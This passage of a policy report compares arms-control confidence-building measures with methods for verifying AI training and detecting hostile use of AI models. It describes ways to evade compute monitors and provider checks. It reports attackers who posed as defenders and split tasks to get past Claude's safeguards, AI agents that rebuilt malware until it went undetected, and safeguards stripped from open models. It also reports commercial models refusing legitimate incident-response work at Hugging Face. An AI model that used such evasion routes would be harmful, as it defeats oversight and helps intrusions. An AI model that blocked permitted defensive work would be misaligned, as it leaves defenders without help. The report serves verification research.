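Since 2009, China and Russia have had a binding agreement to notify each other of launches towards each other's territory. Each side may leave two launches a year unannounced. This protects some secrecy and means that one missing notice is not a crisis, but an attacker could also claim that an unannounced launch was one of the permitted exceptions. In May 2026 the United States said it had proposed launch notices among all five recognised nuclear powers, which include China. The Congressional Research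 Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* quotes the State Department as saying that its efforts "have not yet gained consensus".

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and each has since complained that the other failed to announce launches. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one that crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Indian officials did not use any of the hotlines between the two countries to explain, and acknowledged the accident only two days later.

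### Military exercises in Europe

An army preparing to invade looks much like an army on exercise until it crosses the border. During the Cold War, European governments tried to reduce this ambiguity by announcing exercises in advance. Their first attempt, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, did not provide for inspections. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Poland, where a trade union movement was challenging the communist government, but did not say how many troops would take part. There were around 100,000.

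The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the rules stricter, and the Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, later lowered the thresholds.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce exercises from | 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Invite observers from | Voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
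| Inspections a state must accept | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year, plus visits to check data on its forces |

The main novelty of the Stockholm Document was its inspections. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of a request, and the host could not refuse. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, although the Soviet Union had treated such visits as spying a few years earlier.

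The Stockholm Document's good record is weak evidence by itself that its measures worked, because it coincided with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Inspectors could confirm that Soviet exercises were getting smaller, but inspections probably did not cause the reduction. The measures faced a harder test when a Russian government again wanted to use its army against a neighbour.

Russia used an exemption in the Vienna Document that negotiators had meant for tests of readiness. If commanders give their own troops no warning of an exercise, the state has to announce it only when it begins, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014, Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in its western and central regions. The next day, soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The exercise drew attention to one part of Ukraine's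 border while Russia was taking territory elsewhere.

Russia could also stay just below a threshold. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than the number at which the Vienna Document would have required them to invite observers. Western officials estimated that several times as many took part, counting the other exercises Russia held at the same time.

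In February 2022 Ukraine used another part of the Vienna Document, which lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity and gives the other state 48 hours to reply. Russia did not explain, and invaded on 24 February. Its silence was evidence of hostile intent, but most governments already had better evidence from satellite photographs of the troops and months of invasion warnings from American officials.

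SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that negotiators had come to think about the whole continent because huge armies faced each other in Central Europe during the Cold War. It judged that the local measures states had tried "delivered only limited successes". Since 2023 Russia has not supplied the yearly data on its forces that the Vienna Document requires. Other states still inspect one another, which is useful practice but does not address the main danger.

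### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory. Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year, with 72 hours' notice, and its officers could inspect the aircraft and ride along. The cameras could show details down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and any member could get copies of the pictures.

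American spy satellites could already see more than that. The treaty mattered more to countries without them, and it produced pictures that everyone could cite openly in an argument. By 2020 the 34 members had carried out more than 1,500 flights.

Russia accepted most flights under the Open Skies Treaty but restricted some. It limited their length over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept them away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2019 it refused to let one flight pass over a large military exercise. The United States responded with restrictions over Alaska and Hawaii, and withdrew from the treaty in November 2020. Supporters of the withdrawal said that Russia was using its own flights to map American infrastructure, though the flights were legal and American officers were on board.

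Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of its territory to the United States. They gave no promise that satisfied Russia, and it left in December 2021. Two months later, when the Russian army was massed around Ukraine, European governments had no right to fly over Russia, though flights would have added little to what commercial satellites were already showing. The treaty remains in force for the other members, who can still fly over one another's territory.

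### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) describes the treaty's yearly declarations as an attempt to make up for this through openness. In 1986 members agreed to declare disease outbreaks and the laboratories built to contain the most dangerous germs, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and defence research.

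For decades most members did not send one. The number rose to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and another 101 had arrived by mid-August 2025. The convention had 189 members, so even in the best of these years only about 60% sent one.

A higher submission rate would not solve the main problem, which is that the declarations do not reliably show whether a state is complying. The Soviet Union's declarations in the late 1980s omitted the secret weapons programme it was running at the time. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations lack the detail needed to judge compliance. They may help in more modest ways, since to fill in the forms a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing.

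A working group is trying to strengthen the convention, including the declarations. By 18 August 2026 delegates had agreed on 90.6% of its report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Agreement was further off than that figure suggests, because the group decides by consensus and had set aside several of the hardest questions. Its last session was due to begin on 7 December.

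### Hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, using teleprinters to avoid relying on hurried translation over the telephone. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

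A hotline can also help enemies who are already fighting. In May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations agreed to a ceasefire by telephone. Outside pressure contributed, but the two officers already had a hotline that their predecessors had used for decades.

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Either ministry must request a call 48 hours ahead, except in emergencies. Alberque and colleagues found that many attempted calls had failed, partly because Chinese officers need the Communist Party's approval to talk to the Americans. But American officials completed several calls in 2018, and China initiated one for the first time in 2019.

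China cut off most military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, later saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Senior military contacts resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November.

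China left hotline calls unanswered even though the equipment was working. The Pentagon believes that China uses military contacts to reward or punish the United States. Alberque and colleagues give another reason. They say Chinese officials fear that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks with ships and aircraft near China. On that view, leaving calls unanswered helps keep those forces away. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents will have the same problem if either side sees an advantage in leaving the other uncertain.

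### What do the successes have in common?

The ratings below are judgements, and "unknown" usually means that governments have published too little to tell.

| Measure | Were obligations kept? | Fewer incidents? | Crises defused? | Intentions read better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Mostly | Yes, though détente may have helped | Probably in 1973 | Slightly |
| US-Russian launch notices | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, about single launches |
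| Hague Code | Unevenly | Unknown | Unknown | Slightly |
| Stockholm and Vienna Documents | Mostly, until Russia began to evade them | Unknown | Not in 2014 or 2022 | Yes in the late 1980s, little since |
| Open Skies | Mostly, until 2020 | Unknown | Not in 2022 | Slightly |
| Biological declarations | By about 60% of members at best | Unknown | No known case | No, in the Soviet case |
| US-Soviet hotline | Yes | Unknown | Yes, in 1967 | Yes, about single actions |
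| US-Chinese defence line | Often not answered | No sign of it | Not in 2023 | Little |

Alberque and colleagues concluded that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while ambitious and intrusive ones often fail. The joint warning centre in Moscow and the 1988 launch notices fit this pattern. But the Hague Code is also modest and has a patchy record, while Open Skies was very intrusive and lasted 18 years. An agreement's modesty seems to matter less than whether it specifies who must do what, and by when.

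The measures with the best records also let each side detect a breach without the other's help. A captain could see a mock attack, and radar could track a missile. These measures made people who would suffer from a mistake, such as naval officers, responsible for handling breaches and gave them a routine for raising them. The Norwegian notice and the Chinese hotline lacked a dependable link to someone who could act in time.

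#### Do they work only when states already want calm?

A sceptic would say that these promises change nothing, because states keep them only when they have no wish to fight. The Vienna Document supports this view, since it worked while Moscow was withdrawing from Eastern Europe but failed when Moscow wanted Crimea.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement does not fit so well. The two navies kept meeting through the worst years of the late Cold War. A review of Winkler's book published by Air University, the US Air Force's college system, says he shows that navies can cooperate "not just despite broader political tensions but also because of them". Hostile encounters gave both sides more reason to want rules. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, including years when they fought.

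Russia's conduct since 2022 is the most helpful comparison because the same government treated two measures differently during the same war. It ignored the Vienna Document but kept notifying the United States of missile launches. Hiding its plans helped it attack Ukraine, while an unannounced launch could have alarmed American radar crews and started a nuclear war that Russia did not want.

The sceptic is therefore partly right. These measures can work between unfriendly governments, but only if both sides fear the same accident more than they value surprise. A government can meet that condition for one kind of act and not for another, so its notices are good evidence about the acts they cover but very poor evidence about anything else it may be planning.

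## What can monitoring of AI chips and data centres show about their use?

Radar crews can compare a missile launch notice with the missile's path. An agreement that required governments to declare large AI training runs would need a similar check of each declaration against what the machines did. These runs are large enough to give outsiders something to monitor. Outsiders may be able to learn how much computation took place and whether it trained a model or ran a finished one, but it is much harder to learn what the work was for.

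### How long does it take to cross a threshold?

Many proposals set a threshold of total compute above which a developer must declare a training run or ask permission. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The time a data centre needs to reach such a threshold is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

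Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 such chips would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days.

The total number of operations used to train a model cannot show what the model is for. In the hospital example, the health ministry and the intelligence service use the same model, so the total is identical for both.

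### Estimating size from outside

States can use some monitoring methods without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial records and tips from insiders. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment and give off a lot of heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The 100,000-chip site would use about ten times that much power and would be hard to miss. A 10-megawatt site would need most of a year to reach 10^26 operations by itself, but several sites can train one model together. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the worst-case assumption that developers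 will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

The research group Epoch AI has already used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to find large sites that house 15% of the world's estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips. This evidence indicates a site's rough size but not its use, since the same building can train or run models for any customer.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Few companies can make these chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore record new chips at the factory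 and follow them to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 100,000 chips in the example are half of one per cent of the world total, so a register that covered 99% of all chips could still miss enough for two such data centres. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with small measurement errors at large plants.

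A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and somebody who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart thought this method would need better protection against tampering, but that inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

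### Reading the power supply

Training and inference produce different patterns of power use in a data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then use less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. During inference, chips run a finished model to handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use has no regular cycle.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's incoming supply could detect that beat. In simulations, with two or more readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They then tried eight disguises. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of the runs from a full day of readings. This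 disguise also meant that small models needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same standard. If a large model needed the same increase, the 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

All of these results come from simulated data centres. The method also responds to any regular cycle, so other workloads with a similar cycle could trigger it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested real hardware, though only one chip and a small model. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work, and had software flag any readings that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. With this approach, the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. Earlier researchers instead trained software on labelled examples. They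 got 97 or 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but in one study detection fell to 43% against an unfamiliar disguise.

Kimpson's check depends on a reference recording, and an operator who corrupted that recording could hide training without setting off an alarm. False alarms might also be a problem at scale, since the test produced one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but at that rate 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of sensors going off together.

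Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation was done, because the energy used by one operation varies with the data, the chip's voltage and the number format. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much undeclared computation could escape notice on Nvidia's A100 chips, as a share of the most the machine could have done in the same period using its declared number format. The worst-case share was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster format. One schedule hid at least 41%. The tightest extra restrictions, including a right to re-run the declared work, reduced the worst-case share to 5.9%. If the same share applied to the 100,000 chips, their owner could still hide 10^26 operations in about 196 days.

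### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only small amounts of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggested dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. The slow connections would physically limit what the equipment can do, as did the missing bomb bay that exempted some aircraft under SALT II.

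This method requires no access to anyone's code, and Scher and Thiergart thought that minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. Training methods that need less communication would make it less effective. It also doesn't control how people use a finished model, so each group could still run the flaw-finding model against foreign hospitals.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would timestamp and hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The verifier could keep the hashes without seeing the traffic. If challenged, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the hashed traffic.

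### Attestation and re-running declared work

In attestation, a chip checks the software it is about to run, signs the result with its secret key and keeps a log that is hard to alter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judged that such features could eventually give the clearest view of what chips do. Some chips already have versions of these features to protect customers' data. But in an agreement between rivals, the chip's owner may be trying to cheat, with a government's resources and physical possession of the chip. The verifying state may not trust the manufacturer either.

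Alternatively, a separate secure processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Engineers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips.

Operators may also write false logs. A United Nations brief (2025) warned that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. A verifier can test a log by repeating random samples of the recorded work on trusted machines. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind that splits training and inference into blocks. The operator records hashes for each block, and the customer re-runs chosen blocks in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a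 processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read.

Checking a computation by repeating it also requires an honest repeat to give the same answer. AI chips do many approximate calculations in parallel, and people often treat small differences in the results as random noise, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern systems can reproduce their outputs exactly if the verifier knows certain settings, which removes that excuse, at least for inference.

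Sampling can expose false entries but not missing ones. To find missing work, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the total declared work with the site's total use of compute. The 29-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95% of the chip-hours at a 100,000-chip site, the owner would need about 19 months to complete that many operations with the remaining 5%.

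Monitoring chips and data centres comes closest to revealing purpose, because a verifier can learn which model, code and data an operator used. But in the hospital example, the two governments' logs could match until the break-in began. A government that intends to attack could also prove all three claims that Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as examples of what operators might prove: that their chips only run finished models, that the model in use has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

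### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 overview of Scher and Thiergart's work, says that countries could do this almost immediately with current technology. Countries would first have to agree to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors could not tell what the servers were computing just by looking at them.

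Staff are the most likely source of evidence about purpose. An engineer may know that a project is meant to attack hospitals even if nothing in the code shows it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet defector, could explain more about what Biopreparat's laboratories were for than photographs of the buildings could show.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are security features in chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Programmes that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that paid three people $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. An engineer who reported their own government to a rival would take a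 much greater risk than a banker who went to a domestic regulator. A government can also hide a project's purpose from most of the people working on it.

### How much of this works in 2026?

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the tests and proposals above.

| Method | Quantity | Training or inference? | Purpose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy data | Rough size of large sites | Little | No | In use |
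| Chip inventories | Number and location of chips | No | No | Counting could start now; remote location checks need better security |
| Power sensors | Only a loose limit | Yes, in tests | No | Simulations and small experiments |
| Network limits | Limit the size of a joint training run | Make large-scale training inefficient | No | Probably feasible with minor changes |
| Network taps | Help to account for all work | Yes, combined with re-running | Little | Designs and pilots |
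| Attestation | Potentially precise | Yes | Only what code and data reveal | Partly available, but vulnerable to a determined state |
| Re-running samples | Confirms declared work | Yes | Only what code and data reveal | Early pilots |
| Inspectors | Chips at the site | Some, with access to logs | Rarely | Available if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the person knows | Available, but unpredictable |

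In a 2025 report, Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable at the time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they thought the same effort would improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

By August 2026, some of this work had moved to physical hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the field, was building a system to re-run computations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network taps. Another firm, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks and published both its failures and its successes.

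Neither project is close to policing a treaty. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that an immediate ban on training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow permitted work to resume. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of the think tank IFP, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They warned in their letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI development deliberately.

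### A US-Chinese agreement to declare training runs

The governments concerned may not accept monitoring even if it works. Daley (2026) explored this in *Proving the Negative* with an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run on covered chips that used more than an agreed amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

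The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, while leaving both free to develop AI. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thought this plausible only if neither government expected a small lead to become permanent. A government that hoped to win decisively would have little reason to warn its rival.

The warning would also have to come quickly. With 100,000 chips, a run that crosses the threshold takes 29 days, so a monthly report might arrive after the owner had copied the finished model. Daley wrote that detection this late provides information but no warning.

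He gave three warnings from the history of arms control. One is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, in which the access that reassures one state exposes the other. A monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

Daley also warns that better monitoring technology can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite pictures and hiring records. The agency could also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI. Finally, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to warn that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and that some exploit uncertainty to block a deal.

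He argued that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival country then demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the process because the same analysis that finds violations can also extract secrets.

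### Three inspections or seven?

Daley's main example was the dispute over nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both governments knew that instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed that year left out underground tests.

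Science alone could not have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would find it 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14%. Inspectors could improve on this by picking the most suspicious tremors, but the right number would still depend on how much harm one missed test would do, how much risk of exposure would deter a cheat, and how many foreign inspectors the host could tolerate.

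Opponents of a complete ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and what would happen if it failed.

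Negotiators setting an AI threshold would similarly have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. The 87% daily detection rate in the power-meter simulations might satisfy a government that expected cheating to take months, but it would be less reassuring to one that thought a single short run could be decisive.

### Can monitors check compliance without learning secrets?

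As a remedy, Daley proposed filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The INF Treaty's neutron reading, which revealed little about the warhead, came close to this. Daley called it "conjecture" whether anyone could achieve this for AI computing against a hostile state.

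Harack and colleagues were more optimistic. They concluded that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, even assuming efficient training across many sites, rapid progress in algorithms, secret military and intelligence uses of AI, and treaties that cover those secret uses. Under one of their schemes, data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification. A separate data centre that both sides had checked would then run calculations designed to protect private information.

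Dong Ting of Tsinghua University made a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some narrow claims, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass certain proofs of inference using little computation, so a valid proof may establish less than it appears to. Daley added that a proof can limit what its own record reveals, but not what an intelligence agency learns from other sources.

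The optimists argue persuasively that monitors could learn much less than an inspector with full access would. Their answer to Daley's political point is weaker, since a government can always call the remaining risk too high. But the feedback loop he describes is not inevitable. In 1963 the Soviet Union rejected seven inspections a year. It later let American inspectors watch a missile factory around the clock under the INF Treaty, because its leaders had changed their minds about what they wanted from an agreement.

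Specialists can do some of the groundwork before governments reach that point. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from China and the West, called for mutually trusted research on verification methods. Daley also favoured joint testing. He noted that an international group of scientists had spent two decades on the methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he thought AI would not allow that much time.

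### Why thresholds lose their value

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After a year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train would need only about 3.3 × 10^25. The 100,000 chips could train it in under ten days, and its developer would not have to declare it.

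Governments could lower the threshold, but smaller runs are harder to find. A site with 10,000 chips could reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that, as governments lower the threshold, the search for hidden computing capacity will fail before controls on known sites or new chips do. Tracking every new chip would help, because inspectors would then need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

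A limit on training also does not cover what people do with a model afterwards. Reasoning models can solve harder problems by doing more calculation before they answer, which may give them new abilities without another training run. At the same 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. That is more than twelve times the training threshold, but none of it would count if the chips were used only for inference. Daley accepted that training compute is only a temporary warning sign and that monitors would have to change what they measure.

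An agreement could count inference as well as training. The count would then include the use of a model that finds software flaws, along with the everyday computing of banks, hospitals and government offices. A health ministry and an intelligence service could still report the same number of operations, so the count would not show what either used the model for.

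## Can hostile use of an AI model be recognised as it happens?

The company that runs an AI model can read what people ask it to do, which sensors in a data centre cannot show. If the health ministry and the intelligence service in the hospital example rented the same flaw-finding model, its provider could see which computers each was probing. Providers already search their records for attackers and have caught several state-linked groups, though usually after the break-ins had begun.

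### What a provider can see

A provider has four main signals, and an attacker has a way around each.

| Signal | What it can show | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | Whether the customer wants a flaw found, exploited or repaired | Ask only for steps a defender also needs |
| Identity | Who holds the account | Use a front company or a stolen access key |
| Target ownership | Whether the customer owns the target or has permission to test it | Fake the permission, or work on a private copy |
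| Pattern over time | Whether separate requests add up to an intrusion | Spread the work over many accounts |

In computer security, the content of a request is the weakest signal of intent, because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Ownership of the target is more closely related to intent, since a defender normally has the owner's permission. But the intelligence service could install the rival hospitals' software on its own machines and use the model to find flaws there, and the provider would see only a customer testing its own computers. The service could then break into the hospitals' systems later with other tools.

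### Attackers who posed as defenders

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hacking methods, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked routine. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, but only after the campaign had begun.

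Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole technology from drone suppliers. People chose the targets, and automated workflows did much of the other work. When security software detected one of the operator's malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it.

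The same report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They used one victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so an identity check based on the key would have pointed to the victim. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted, so those companies' records would have made the attacker look like a helpful researcher.

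The speed of attacks is another difficulty. One of these intruders went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a provider that reviewed suspicious accounts the next morning would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

Published cases include only attackers whom a provider caught and chose to describe. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may have hidden their activity better. An American company might also be unwilling, or legally unable, to disclose an operation by American intelligence, so Chinese or Russian officials have little reason to treat its reports as a complete record.

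### Why most alarms are false

Hostile requests are rare, so even an accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore raises about 100,000 flags a day, of which only 95 are right. This follows from Bayes' rule, because only one request in 100,000 is hostile to begin with. If checking a flag takes five minutes, checking a day's flags takes more than 8,300 hours. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one benign request in 105,000.

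Looking at customers instead of single requests helps a great deal if the false alarms are random. If 100,000 customers send 100 requests each and one customer sends all the hostile ones, a benign customer would get one flag on average and the attacker about 95. By reviewing only customers with at least ten flags, the provider would find the attacker and almost never review anyone else.

False alarms cluster on security firms, whose routine work looks like an attack. If 1,000 such customers produced all the false alarms, each would have about 100 flags, and an attacker would be one of 1,001 suspicious customers. The attacker could also send each hostile request from a different account, so that no account had more than one correct flag.

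Software can do much of the checking. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs that its models had reached the internet and attacked real systems. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The search took place after the attacks, though, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents.

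### Checking permission instead of intent

Vetted-access schemes give approved defenders a model that refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI's scheme, whose members include banks and security companies, ties access to identity checks and accountability, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malicious software, or carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing.

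Like the treaties on bombers and missiles, such schemes replace a question about intent with facts that somebody can check. A security firm can show a contract with the hospital whose network it is testing, and the hospital can confirm it. In the illustrative case, a provider that had vetted 950 of the 1,000 defenders would have only 51 suspicious customers left to investigate, including the attacker. But if the attacker had also passed the vetting, investigating the remaining 50 would not find the attacker.

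Permission is harder to define when the customer is a government. An intelligence service may have its own government's authorisation to enter a foreign hospital's network, and a provider in the same country might accept that as permission. But for an agreement between states, permission from the network's owner is what matters.

Defenders also have to be vetted before an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to The Stack, the team complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines to study more than 17,000 log entries. Axios' *Hugging Face says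 AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives much the same account.

That analysis was plainly defensive, yet no outside provider could monitor it. A user's move to a private copy of a model is therefore weak evidence of hostility.

### What providers cannot see

An attacker can avoid providers by using an open model, one whose weights are published. Users can quickly remove the safeguards from such a model, as Forkast noted of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of developing exploits, beating GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests models, estimated that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide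 margin* reports that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. An attacker refused by every provider might therefore get an open model with hacking ability similar to today's best closed models within about half a year.

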